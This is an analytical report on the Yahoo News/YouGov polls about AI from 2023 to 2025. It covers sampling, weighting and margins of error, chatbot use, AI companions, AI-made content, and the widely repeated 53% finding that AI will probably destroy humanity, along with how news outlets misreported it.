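# Yahoo News/YouGov polls on AI danger, chatbots and regulation, 2023–2025

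## How are the Yahoo News/YouGov polls made, and when did they ask about AI?

Yahoo News commissions national polls of American adults from YouGov, a firm that surveys people online. The polls mostly cover politics, including presidential approval, voting intentions and the state of the economy. In October 2025, one poll also included a long set of questions about artificial intelligence (AI). It is the source of the widely repeated figure that 53% of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity.

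Yahoo News commissions each poll, chooses the subjects and reports the results to its readers. YouGov finds and interviews the respondents and publishes two sets of figures. The toplines list every question with the percentage of the whole sample giving each answer. The crosstabs split the same answers by group, such as age, party or income. Each round of interviewing, with its own dates, sample and questionnaire, is called a wave.

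YouGov also conducts polls for other sponsors, some of which explain the arrangement more fully than Yahoo does. In its methodology statement for the *Survey of American Adults* (2026), the UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion says it sponsored the survey and designed the questionnaire, while YouGov was responsible for fieldwork. The notes to Yahoo's polls state only that YouGov conducted the survey, not who wrote the questions. A poll that YouGov ran for a university, CBS News or *The Economist* is that sponsor's poll, even where the methods are very similar.

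### Where AI sits in the questionnaire

The toplines of the October 2025 wave, which Yahoo/YouGov (2025) published with the crosstabs and method notes in one file, run to 89 numbered questions. The first 31 cover the direction of the country, Donald Trump's approval rating, grocery prices, tariffs, the government shutdown then under way and the demolition of the White House's East Wing to make room for a ballroom. Questions 32 to 54 are about AI. After them come loneliness and friendship, Halloween, children in restaurants and baseball's World Series, and the last eight record the respondent's sex, age, politics and income. (Anyone looking up the crosstabs should search by wording, because by the Halloween items their numbering runs one ahead of the toplines.)

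The AI questions start with AI-made content online and whether people can recognise it. They then cover chatbots, emotional and romantic attachment to them, AI's effect on the respondent's life and on humanity, and five predictions about the future. The last prediction is about AI destroying humanity. By then a respondent has answered more than fifty questions, many of them on gloomy subjects. Fatigue and mood could both have affected the answers, though neither effect can be measured from the published figures.

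Yahoo and YouGov tested the effect of question wording elsewhere in the same wave. YouGov asked a random half of the sample the East Wing question in neutral words, and asked the other half a version that quoted Trump praising the project. Approval was 26% in both halves. But everyone who was asked an AI question saw the same version of it, so the poll itself can't show how much the wording affected the answers.

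### From the panel to the percentages

YouGov recruits respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. For each poll, it selects panel members who together should resemble the adult population and interviews them online. It interviewed 1,770 adults from October 23 to 27, 2025.

The resulting sample never matches the population exactly, so YouGov weights it, counting some respondents more than others. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 15% of the sample. Each of them would count as 20/15, or about 1.33 respondents, and people in over-represented groups would count as less than one. YouGov weights for several traits at once, which in the October wave were gender, age, race, education, turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election, party identification and current voter registration.

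The demographic targets came from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, so they were six years old. YouGov set the party target at its estimate for the time of the 2024 election, 31% Democratic and 33% Republican. The target in the July 2023 wave was 33% Democratic and 27% Republican, according to the notes in Yahoo News' *Yahoo! News Survey* (2023). This change could account for a small part of any difference between the two waves on questions that divide the parties.

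The October weights ranged from 0.1 to 6.5, with a mean of 1. One respondent with the highest weight therefore counted as much as 65 with the lowest, and moved a full-sample result by almost 0.4 of a percentage point. That hardly matters to a finding of 53%, but two such respondents could produce a finding of 1%.

For UMass Lowell's poll, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a model of the population on gender, age, race and education. Yahoo's notes do not mention this step, and it is unclear whether YouGov did anything similar for Yahoo.

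### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range within which a result should fall in 95 of 100 samples drawn and weighted the same way. YouGov used one formula for both waves:

margin = 100 × √((1 + CV²) / n)

*n* is the number of respondents, and CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean. If everyone counted equally, CV would be zero and the formula would reduce to 100/√n. More uneven weights make the result depend more on a few heavily weighted people, which widens the margin of error.

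In July 2023 YouGov interviewed 1,638 adults, and the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The coefficient of variation (CV) was therefore 0.5, and the margin of error, √((1 + CV²)/n), works out to √(1.25/1,638), or about 2.76 percentage points. The published figure is ±2.7. Rounding probably explains the gap. For example, a standard deviation of 0.47 would round to 0.5 and give a margin of 2.7.

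The October 2025 poll had a larger sample than the July 2023 poll but also a larger margin of error, ±3.1 percentage points, because the standard deviation of its weights had risen to 0.8. Dividing the sample size by 1 + CV², where CV is the weights' coefficient of variation, gives the number of equally weighted respondents that would deliver the same precision. That number was about 1,310 in July 2023 and about 1,080 in October 2025. The October sample evidently needed more correction to fit its targets, which reduced precision by more than the extra interviews increased it.

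The formula gives the margin of error for a result near 50%, where it is widest. (The multiplier of 100 comes from rounding 1.96 standard errors at that point.) Near 10% or 90%, the margin is about three-fifths as wide, or just under 2 points in October 2025.

The ±3.1-point margin also applies only to questions asked of the whole sample, and many of the AI questions were not. YouGov asked only the 58% who had ever used a chatbot, about 1,027 people, how often they used one and how helpful they found it. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for these questions it is 3.1/√0.58, or about ±4.1 points. The same calculation for other groups in the October crosstabs gives the figures below. They are approximate because they use weighted group sizes and assume that the weights vary as much within each group as in the full sample.

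| Group, October 2025 | Weighted size | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,770 | ±3.1 |
| Have used an AI chatbot | 1,027 | ±4.1 |
| Republicans | 564 | ±5.5 |
| Democrats | 539 | ±5.6 |
| Aged 65 and over | 378 | ±6.7 |
| Aged 18–29 | 362 | ±6.9 |
| Black adults | 221 | ±8.8 |

Comparisons between groups are even less precise, because both figures have sampling error. That error could plausibly explain any gap between Democrats and Republicans smaller than about 8 points.

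### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. YouGov states in its notes to both waves that it excludes other kinds of error, such as bias in who joins the panel and who responds to a particular survey.

Polls that use a probability panel have more protection against the first. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, recruits its American Trends Panel by drawing random samples of home addresses across the country. For *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), it surveyed 11,201 members of that panel. Nearly every adult had some chance of selection, and people could not volunteer. Many of those invited will decline, but random recruitment still gives the margin of error a firmer basis. With an opt-in panel, the margin holds only if the volunteers resemble everyone else after weighting.

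YouGov weights directly on past vote, so its respondents may well resemble adults overall in how they vote. That weighting also produced the close split between Kamala Harris and Trump voters in the October toplines (31% and 32%), so the split is not evidence of accuracy. The resemblance is less certain on AI, because YouGov's list of weighting traits doesn't include time spent online or readiness to try new software. People who sign up for internet surveys plausibly spend more time online and try new software more readily than the average adult of the same age and education. If so, the poll would overstate chatbot use. It is much harder to guess how the bias would affect opinions about danger.

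News coverage tends to leave out this distinction. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) repeated Yahoo's description of a "nationally representative sample". The phrase comes from YouGov and describes what selection and weighting are meant to achieve, but a reader could easily take it to mean that YouGov picked people at random from the population.

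Some respondents also answer dishonestly or without reading the question. An online panel is open to people who click through for the reward and to people who enjoy giving absurd answers. They distort results most when the true figure is small. If 3% of a sample always chose the more dramatic answer, a true figure of 50% would come out at 51.5%, but a true figure of zero would come out at 3%, which a headline writer could report as millions of Americans.

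The rarest behaviours in the October wave are therefore the least reliable findings. Yahoo/YouGov reported that 1% of adults already had a romantic relationship with a chatbot companion. If 3% of respondents had picked at random among the question's six answers, half a percent of the sample would have chosen "I already have", enough to account for much of the result and possibly all of it.

The same wave also gives a rough ceiling on random clicking. YouGov asked whether people would consider wearing an AI companion device, such as a necklace, and again offered "I already have" among six answers. The share choosing it rounded to 0%, so it was below half a percent. Random clickers would pick that answer about one time in six, so the share should have been higher if many more than 3% of respondents had been clicking at random. This is mildly reassuring, but the check wouldn't detect people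 who skimmed the question and picked whatever sounded reasonable, or who were inclined to call any prediction "somewhat likely".

Pollsters can include trick questions to catch inattentive respondents, or discard interviews completed implausibly fast. YouGov describes no such checks in its notes to the two waves. It may run them routinely across its panel, but the files don't include a count of discarded interviews, so readers have no estimate of how many careless answers remain.

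### Which waves asked about AI

Two Yahoo questionnaires, 27 months apart, give a definite answer.

| Wave | Sample | Margin | Numbered questions | Questions on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 July 2023 | 1,638 adults | ±2.7 | 78 | None |
| 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | ±3.1 | 89 | 32–54 |

It is a little surprising that the July 2023 poll didn't ask about AI, since ChatGPT had been public for more than seven months and Pew fielded its own questions about AI two weeks later. Yahoo News instead asked about Joe Biden's fitness for office, the Republican primary, Trump's indictment over classified documents, climate change, reparations for slavery and inflation. The questionnaire uses the phrase "existential threat" in a question about the climate.

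The date of a wave is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it asked about AI. Yahoo's topics follow the news, and even a wave from the middle of an AI boom may have no questions about it. The October 2025 wave is the only one confirmed to have asked about AI. Yahoo's other waves between 2023 and 2026 may have done so too, but each questionnaire would need to be checked.

YouGov also asks about AI in polls for other sponsors, which are easy to mistake for Yahoo News polls. It surveyed 2,064 adults about AI for CBS News on 13–15 May 2026 (CBS News, 2026). It also included questions on AI in a poll of 1,559 adults for *The Economist* on 25–27 July 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Unlike the Yahoo News polls, the *Economist* poll included only US citizens.

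## How many Americans used chatbots, and what did they think of them?

In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late October 2025, 58% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot at some point. YouGov gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI as examples. It asked only these users (1,035 after weighting) the next nine questions, on habits and satisfaction, but asked everyone about AI companions and AI-made content.

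The share of Americans who had used a chatbot varied most by age. It was 82% among people aged 18 to 29, 68% at 30 to 44, 54% at 45 to 64 and 33% at 65 and over. It was also higher among people with family incomes of $100,000 or more (71%) than among those below $50,000 (52%). The gap between Democrats (60%) and Republicans (54%) is small enough to be due to chance. YouGov published no split by education, and income is only a rough substitute.

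Most of these people used chatbots only sometimes (34%) or rarely (33%), while 22% used them "frequently" and 11% every day. That means about 6% of all adults used one daily, 19% used one daily or frequently, and another 19% had used one but rarely did.

### Why Pew's figures are lower

The share of U.S. adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). For the second survey, Pew interviewed 5,119 adults on 17–23 February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Yahoo's 58% is 9 points above Pew's figure from four months later. Sampling error could plausibly explain a gap of 3 or 4 points, but not 9.

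The dates make the gap harder to explain, because chatbot use was rising and the earlier poll should have produced the lower figure. If use grew steadily between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and February 2026, it would have been about 46% when YouGov conducted the Yahoo poll, which leaves about 12 points unexplained.

Wording probably explains much of the 12-point gap between Yahoo's figure and Pew's. YouGov asked "Have you ever used an AI chatbot", while Pew asked in 2026 "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would answer yes to YouGov and quite possibly no to Pew. The 19% of adults who told YouGov they rarely used a chatbot are the most likely to have answered the two questions differently. If half of them had said no to Pew's version, Yahoo's figure would have been about 49%. Nearly two-thirds would have had to say no to explain the whole gap. That may be too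 many, since 31% of the users in Pew's survey reported using chatbots less often than several times a week. YouGov also named six chatbots as examples, while Pew named three, and the longer list may have reminded some people of a chatbot they had forgotten.

The panels differ as well. YouGov's is opt-in, while Gottfried and colleagues used Pew's randomly recruited one. Pew also conducted 189 of the interviews by telephone and weighted the results on how often people use the internet. All of this gives people who are seldom online a better chance of being counted properly. (Pew's panel has its own weakness: after refusals and dropouts at every stage, the cumulative response rate was 3%.)

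Wording looks like a bigger cause of the 9-point gap than the panel, though the two can't be separated using the published figures. If Yahoo's sample had too many chatbot enthusiasts, it should also have had more daily users than Pew's, but it had far fewer. Pew found that 24% of all adults used a chatbot at least once a day, four times the share in Yahoo's poll. Some of that difference must come from the answer options. Pew's included "several times a day" and "about once a day", whereas a daily user in Yahoo's poll might have chosen "frequently". But Yahoo's daily and frequent users together were still only 19% of adults.

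The table shows that the gap runs through every group for which the two pollsters used the same or similar categories.

| Group | Had ever used a chatbot (Yahoo, October 2025) | Ever use a chatbot (Pew, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 58% | 49% |
| Aged 18–29 | 82% | 66% |
| Aged 65 and over | 33% | 23% |
| Men | 61% | 50% |
| Women | 56% | 47% |
| White adults | 56% | 46% |
| Black adults | 67% | 49% |
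| Hispanic adults | 57% | 49% |
| Democrats | 60% | 50% |
| Republicans | 54% | 49% |

Pew's party figures include independents who lean towards a party, and Yahoo's do not.

Pew's 33% for August 2024 comes from a question worded more like the one behind Yahoo's 58%, because Pew also asked "Have you ever used" at that time. But Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted the 28% who had heard nothing as non-users. Few of that 28% are likely to have knowingly used one. Growth in use over the 14 months between the polls probably accounts for more than half of the 25-point difference, but the polls differ too much for the two figures to be quoted as a trend.

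For 2026, Pew's 49% is the better estimate of how many people use chatbots, as distinct from having tried one. It is probably already too low, since YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, from later in 2026, found that 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% the previous August. But there may be a limit to how fast non-users will adopt chatbots. Of the non-users in Pew's survey, 67% thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, and not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for only 29%.

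### What people used them for

In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of chatbot users named ChatGPT when asked to choose up to three favourites, while 35% named Gemini and 17% Copilot. Claude and Perplexity had 3% each. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the only chatbot with a clear political following, named by 15% of users who had voted for Trump and 5% of those who had voted for Harris. YouGov also offered Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa as answers, chosen by 15% and 11% respectively. Some respondents evidently counted voice assistants as chatbots, which may have raised the 58% a little.

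YouGov then asked users for the three things they used chatbots for most. The leading answers were:

| Purpose | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Factual questions | 41% |
| In-depth research | 29% |
| Writing help | 25% |
| Fun | 20% |
| Summaries of articles and documents | 16% |
| Making pictures or videos | 16% |
| Composing emails and messages | 15% |

Older users were more likely to choose factual questions (53% of those 65 and over, against 34% of those under 30). Younger users were more likely to choose research, and 14% of those under 30 chose talking through personal issues, compared with 1% of those 65 and over.

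These percentages count only people's top three uses, so they greatly understate how many people have ever used a chatbot for a given purpose. Only 4% of chatbot users in Yahoo's poll put coding in their top three, but in a poll of adult citizens that YouGov (2025) ran for itself in June, 19% of men and 7% of women had used AI to help with coding. Pew asked about each purpose separately and got much higher figures. Among chatbot users in February 2026, 86% used them to search for information, 51% for fun, 42% for medical advice and 20% for emotional support. Among users with jobs, 63% used them for work.

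### Helpful, with reservations

In Yahoo's poll, 85% of chatbot users had found the tools helpful, but only 40% felt mostly positive about their experience.

The answer options explain much of the difference. On helpfulness, people had to call chatbots helpful or unhelpful, or say they were unsure. The 85% who called them helpful included 52% who chose "somewhat helpful" and 33% who chose "very helpful". When asked about their experience, people could also choose "equally positive and negative", and 41% did. Only 15% were mostly negative. Someone who finds a chatbot useful for looking things up but irritating when it gets them wrong could call it helpful and still rate the experience as equally positive and negative. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 61% of users saying chatbots helped their productivity but only 36% enjoying using them a great deal or a fair amount.

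YouGov also asked users whether chatbots made them smarter or dumber. Of those users, 16% chose smarter, 18% dumber, 30% a bit of both and 30% no change. People can't easily observe this effect in themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how chatbots affect thinking.

Answers about social life were more lopsided, with 25% of users feeling that chatbots made them less social, 6% more social, and 55% noticing no change. When Pew asked whether chatbots helped or hurt users' relationships with other people, almost as many thought they helped (13%) as hurt (15%), and 72% thought they did neither. The questions differ, since someone can stay in with a chatbot for an evening without harming a friendship, but Pew's result is still a reason not to make too much of the 25%.

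In the October poll, 3% of chatbot users said they felt addicted to chatbots, and another 5% worried they might become addicted. YouGov let respondents decide what addiction meant, and 3% of users is only about 30 people.

### Companions and romance

YouGov asked all 1,770 respondents, including those who had never used a chatbot, about AI companions. It asked whether they could imagine each of four things for themselves, and then whether each was an acceptable use of chatbots.

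| All adults, October 2025 | Already have, or definitely or probably would | Definitely not | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a companion device | 16% | 52% | 28% | 47% |
| Deep emotional bond | 6% | 71% | 8% | 78% |
| Romantic relationship | 3% | 87% | 6% | 83% |
| Erotic or sexualised relationship | 4% | 88% | 6% | 83% |

Disapproval of romantic relationships with chatbots was high in every group, though higher among Republicans (90%) than Democrats (79%). Only 3% of adults under 30 found such a relationship acceptable, compared with 11% of those aged 30 to 44, who were also the most likely to think they could have one.

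The 1% who already had such a relationship come to about 18 people after weighting. Because the 1% is rounded, the actual figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 9 to 27 respondents. Across the adult population, that range runs from well over a million people to about four million, before allowing for sampling error. Careless answers could account for much of a figure this small. YouGov also didn't define a relationship, so the 18 may include people who once flirted with a chatbot for fun. On the other hand, 83% of the public disapproved, so some people may have hidden a real attachment. The poll is good evidence that such relationships were rare among its respondents, but it provides no basis for estimating how many Americans had one.

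Looser definitions produce much larger numbers. In Pew's survey, 4% of adults, or 8% of chatbot users, used chatbots for companionship, and 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice. Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Companion Poll* (2026) screened 4,031 people in May and classed 36% of those aged 18 to 29 as companion users, along with 14% of those 65 and over. These differences probably have more to do with how each pollster defines companionship than with any change in behaviour between February and May.

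### AI-made content

More people had seen AI-made content than had knowingly used a chatbot to produce anything. In October 2025, 55% of adults thought they saw it online every day or frequently. When Yahoo/YouGov asked about the amount, 59% said they saw it too often, 15% said it was about right and 2% wanted more. Republicans (59%) and Democrats (56%) were about equally likely to say they saw it too often.

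A majority (56%) said they had come across something made by AI that they first thought was real, while 21% said they had not and 22% weren't sure. Being unsure was arguably the most careful answer, since people can only report the mistakes they discovered, and some who answered no may have been fooled without knowing it.

While 54% of Americans were confident that they could tell AI-made content from human work, only 21% were confident that other people could. Just 10% were "very confident" in their own ability. The 33-point gap is hard to justify, because if half the population could tell, many of those "other people" could too. YouGov didn't test anyone's ability, so the poll can't show which judgement was more accurate.

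| All adults, October 2025 | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident they can tell | 75% | 61% | 49% | 36% |
| Confident other people can tell | 32% | 26% | 16% | 13% |
| Had mistaken AI content for real | 65% | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Not sure whether they had | 11% | 19% | 23% | 36% |

The youngest adults were both the most confident and the most likely to report having made a mistake. They may see more AI-made content, or learn sooner that something was fake. Older people had a lower rate of known mistakes, but more than a third of them couldn't say whether they had made one, so the lower rate doesn't show that they were better at spotting fakes.

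## Did most Americans say that AI will destroy humanity?

In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of American adults said it was likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point in the future. More of them chose "somewhat likely" (34%) than "very likely" (20%), and these figures add up to 54% because of rounding. The majority is narrow, and with a margin of error of ±3.1 points, the true share could be as low as 50%.

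### Effects on people's own lives and on humanity

Before asking about the five predictions, YouGov asked respondents whether AI would ultimately have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on their own lives, and what effect it would have on humanity as a whole.

| Expected effect of AI | On own life | On humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 17% | 10% |
| Equally positive and negative | 34% | 29% |
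| Mostly negative | 32% | 47% |
| Not sure | 17% | 13% |

The share of respondents expecting AI to have a mostly negative effect was 15 points higher for humanity than for themselves. Every group in the crosstabs had a gap in the same direction, from 10 points among Black adults to 17 among adults under 45. The gap was only 11 points among those aged 65 and over, so it is unlikely to come mainly from older people expecting the worst to happen after their own lifetimes. Respondents had also rated themselves well above other people at recognising AI-made content, so some of the gap may come from a general habit of expecting to cope better than others.

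The largest difference between groups was by race, with 53% of white adults and 30% of Black adults expecting AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity. Among age groups, this view was most common at ages 45 to 64 (55%). Even among adults under 30, who used chatbots most, 42% expected AI to be mostly bad for humanity and 15% expected it to be mostly good.

### The five predictions

YouGov then asked how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future".

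| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Likely, total | Not very likely | Not likely at all | Unlikely, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving but never surpasses human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 28% | 11% | 39% |
| Can do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 26% | 10% | 36% |
| Becomes advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
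| Becomes too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% | 27% | 10% | 37% |
| Destroys humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 32% | 14% | 47% |

A majority called each prediction likely, and "somewhat likely" was always the most common answer. The total shares who called each prediction likely were within 11 points of each other, which is odd because the predictions included both a cure for cancer and the end of humanity. The end of humanity had the lowest total and the highest share of people who ruled it out.

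### What the question left open

The question set no time limit, so someone who expected AI to destroy humanity by 2030 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in the year 5000. In a 2023 poll that YouGov ran for itself, 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within the next thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten. Yahoo's 53% is therefore poor evidence that most Americans expected a catastrophe in their own lifetimes.

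The question also didn't mention a cause or define "destroy". Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote about the poll for Android Central, would have answered mostly as the majority did, but the danger he described was mainly that scammers and people with agendas would use AI to deceive everyone else until society became a "dystopian nightmare". Some respondents may instead have been thinking of a machine that kills everyone, or of AI-guided weapons, and the poll counted all of these views together.

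Different wording can produce a much lower figure. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reported that 27% of registered voters in mid-2026 thought human extinction because of AI was likely. The restriction to registered voters doesn't explain the difference, since 53% of registered voters in Yahoo's poll called the destruction of humanity likely.

The published table also has no "not sure" answer for the five predictions, although the two questions just before them had one. The weighted base for the destruction item is 1,762 of the 1,770 respondents, so almost nobody skipped it or was left out of the percentages for being unsure. Many of the 13% who had just said they were unsure about AI's effect on humanity must therefore have judged whether it would destroy humanity.

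A "not sure" option could easily have removed the majority. Suppose 13% of respondents had chosen it:

- If they had come from the "likely" and "unlikely" sides in proportion to their size, the 53% would have fallen to about 46%.
- If all of them had otherwise said "somewhat likely", it would have fallen to about 40%.
- If all of them had otherwise said "unlikely", it would have stayed at 53%.

The order of the items may have mattered too. In the published list, AI escaping human control comes right before AI destroying humanity, and the first gives people a reason to believe the second. YouGov may have shuffled the list for each respondent, but it doesn't say in its notes whether it did.

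### Predictions that conflict

Some people must have called two apparently conflicting predictions likely. For instance, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have called both predictions likely.

In general, the overlap between two answers is at least the sum of their percentages minus 100:

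| Two predictions called likely | Calculation | Minimum who called both likely |
|---|---|---|
| Never surpasses human intelligence; too advanced to control | 61 + 63 − 100 | 24% |
| Helps solve problems like cancer; too advanced to control | 60 + 63 − 100 | 23% |
| Never surpasses human intelligence; destroys humanity | 61 + 53 − 100 | 14% |
| Helps solve problems like cancer; destroys humanity | 60 + 53 − 100 | 13% |

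Rounding could move each minimum by about a point. The real overlaps are probably larger than these minimums. If people's answers within each pair had been unrelated, 38% would have called both outcomes in the first pair likely (0.61 × 0.63), and 32% would have done so for cancer and destruction. YouGov could calculate the exact overlaps from individual responses, but the published tables don't include them.

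Some of the pairs are compatible. AI could help cure cancer in one decade and destroy humanity in another, and many researchers who worry about AI believe that both are possible. The first pair is harder to reconcile, because it includes the prediction that AI will escape control by becoming so "intellectually advanced". Someone could still hold both views, since people lose control of things less intelligent than themselves, such as computer viruses, and a system could be very advanced without surpassing humans overall. But it seems unlikely that a quarter of the public had reasoned this way.

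The two broader questions provide another check. Since 53% called the destruction of humanity likely but only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, at least 6% called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. Among people aged 30 to 44, at least 14% did. All of them could have been unsure about AI's overall effect, though that would be strange for someone who expected AI to destroy humanity.

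### Yes-saying, guesswork or real opinions?

Acquiescence is the tendency of some respondents to agree with, or call likely, whatever statement they are shown. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They asked one group whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed with the reverse. Majorities of both groups agreed.

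Something similar seems to have happened with AI. In YouGov's own poll of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 19% thought technology had already become more intelligent than people, another 46% thought it likely to do so eventually, and only 23% thought it unlikely. Yet 61% of Yahoo's respondents had called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The later question was about technology in general, and opinion could have moved in four months, but probably not far enough to explain such different results. More plausibly, many people had no firm view and tended to accept whichever version they saw.

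A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the 53% figure. Assume that the 24% who must have called both of the first pair of predictions likely would have called anything likely, including the destruction of humanity. Removing them leaves 76% of the sample, with 29 points saying destruction was likely and 47 saying it was unlikely. The share calling it likely would then be 29/76, or 38%. This could overstate the effect, since some of the 24% may have meant both answers, or understate it, since 24% is only the minimum overlap.

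Schuman and Presser asked people to agree or disagree, while YouGov asked how likely each prediction was and offered two degrees of "unlikely". Acquiescence should be weaker with that kind of scale, though probably not absent.

The differences between groups also suggest that people were responding to the content of the predictions. The last column below shows the average share of people who called a prediction likely, across all five predictions.

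| Group | Never surpasses humans | Helps solve problems like cancer | Too advanced to control | Destroys humanity | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61% | 66% | 63% | 48% | 61% |
| Women | 61% | 54% | 62% | 58% | 60% |
| Aged 18–29 | 65% | 61% | 55% | 45% | 57% |
| Aged 30–44 | 57% | 63% | 64% | 58% | 61% |
| Aged 45–64 | 59% | 59% | 68% | 59% | 62% |
| Aged 65 and over | 65% | 59% | 61% | 47% | 59% |
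| Democrats | 64% | 61% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
| Republicans | 64% | 57% | 66% | 57% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 55% | 59% | 65% | 56% | 60% |
| Income $100,000 or more | 64% | 67% | 58% | 46% | 60% |

Men and women were about equally ready to call a prediction likely, but women were 12 points less likely than men to expect help with problems like cancer and 10 points more likely to expect destruction. Random answers, or yes-saying alone, would not produce that pattern. The highest and lowest income groups differed in a similar way, with almost identical averages but more optimism among the richer group. The age groups were fairly consistent as well: the youngest and oldest were the most likely to think AI would never surpass humans, and the least likely to think it would destroy them. (The differences on the first of these are small enough to be due to chance.)

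Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, may still have inflated the figures. If it was equally common in every group, it would have raised all the figures without hiding the differences between groups. The comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the overall percentage. It is reasonable to conclude that women were more worried than men, but much less reasonable to conclude that a majority of the public held a considered belief that AI would destroy humanity.

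Some people may also have read "somewhat likely" as meaning a serious possibility. Someone can consistently give two incompatible outcomes a 40% chance each and call both somewhat likely, but can't consistently give both a better than even chance. This would explain why that answer was so popular throughout the list. On this reading, most Americans thought there was a real risk of AI destroying humanity, and roughly the 20% who chose "very likely" expected it. Even that 20% may include some yes-sayers, since 22% chose "very likely" for AI never surpassing human intelligence.

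All three explanations are probably partly right, but the published figures can't show how much each one contributes. A better poll would give opposite versions of each prediction to random halves of the sample, offer everyone a "not sure" answer, and ask for the percentage chance that the prediction will come true by a given date.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call destruction likely, by 9 points, and to call it very likely (27% against 15%). This difference deserves some caution because YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, found a gap in the opposite direction, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. That survey asked about concern, though, and people can be concerned about something they think improbable.

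### How the 53% spread

After Yahoo published the results, other outlets shortened them, often dropping the word "likely". Android Central ran a headline that most Americans think AI "will" destroy humanity one day, though it added that this was "only part of the story". Hildenbrand's column was more careful, listing all five predictions and making clear that each percentage combined "somewhat" and "very" likely. However, he did not comment on the conflicts between the predictions. He introduced the poll by saying that most Americans expected AI to surpass ordinary people's abilities, but the first result in his list was that 61% thought it likely AI would never surpass human intelligence. Creative Collaboration's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reposted the column on 16 November under the same headline.

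Breitbart, a conservative news site, changed "likely" to "could" in its headline. "Could" is a weaker claim that more people would accept, so the headline's number is too low. A person who sees a 5% chance of disaster believes that AI could destroy humanity, but would probably have told YouGov it was "not very likely". Only 14% of respondents chose "not likely at all", so up to 86% might have agreed that it could happen. Jain made the same substitution in a headline about the later poll of registered voters.

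WebProNews, a technology news site, made a more serious mistake. It reported that 23% disagreed with the prediction and 24% were unsure. In the toplines, 47% called the destruction of humanity unlikely, and there was no "unsure" answer. The two figures add up to 47%, so the site may have split the real "unlikely" share in two. Its readers would have thought that believers outnumbered doubters by more than two to one, when the actual split was 53 to 47.

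No AI-safety group, politician or prominent critic of AI is clearly known to have used Yahoo's 53%. This is a little surprising, since the figure would suit a campaign, but campaigners had several similar polls to choose from. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined one of them with a call from Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, to "pump the brakes" on AI until the government had introduced mandatory safeguards and testing. That 63% came from a later poll that Yahoo did not commission. It is easy to confuse with a Yahoo result, because 63% of Yahoo's respondents thought AI would probably become too advanced to control.

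## Do the polls show a trend, or support for regulating or slowing AI?

The Yahoo polls do not establish a trend or measure support for regulating or slowing AI. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question in at least two polls, and only the October 2025 poll is confirmed to have asked about AI. None of its 23 AI questions was about regulation or the pace of development. Most respondents disapproved of romantic relationships with chatbots and thought they saw too much AI-made content, but people can dislike something without wanting the government to regulate it.

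Other sponsors have asked about both subjects, several of them through YouGov, but their results can't be used to extend Yahoo's. YouGov's figures on AI and extinction, for example, come from different questions. Yahoo's figure of 53% in October 2025 comes from a question about how likely the destruction of humanity is, while the figures of 37% in March 2025 and 45% in spring 2026 come from a question about how concerned people are. Combining the three would make it look as if alarm had surged and then faded.

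### Concern about extinction since 2023

In its own research, YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The 2023 results come from a YouGov article, and the later ones from the original files for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026).

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
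| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

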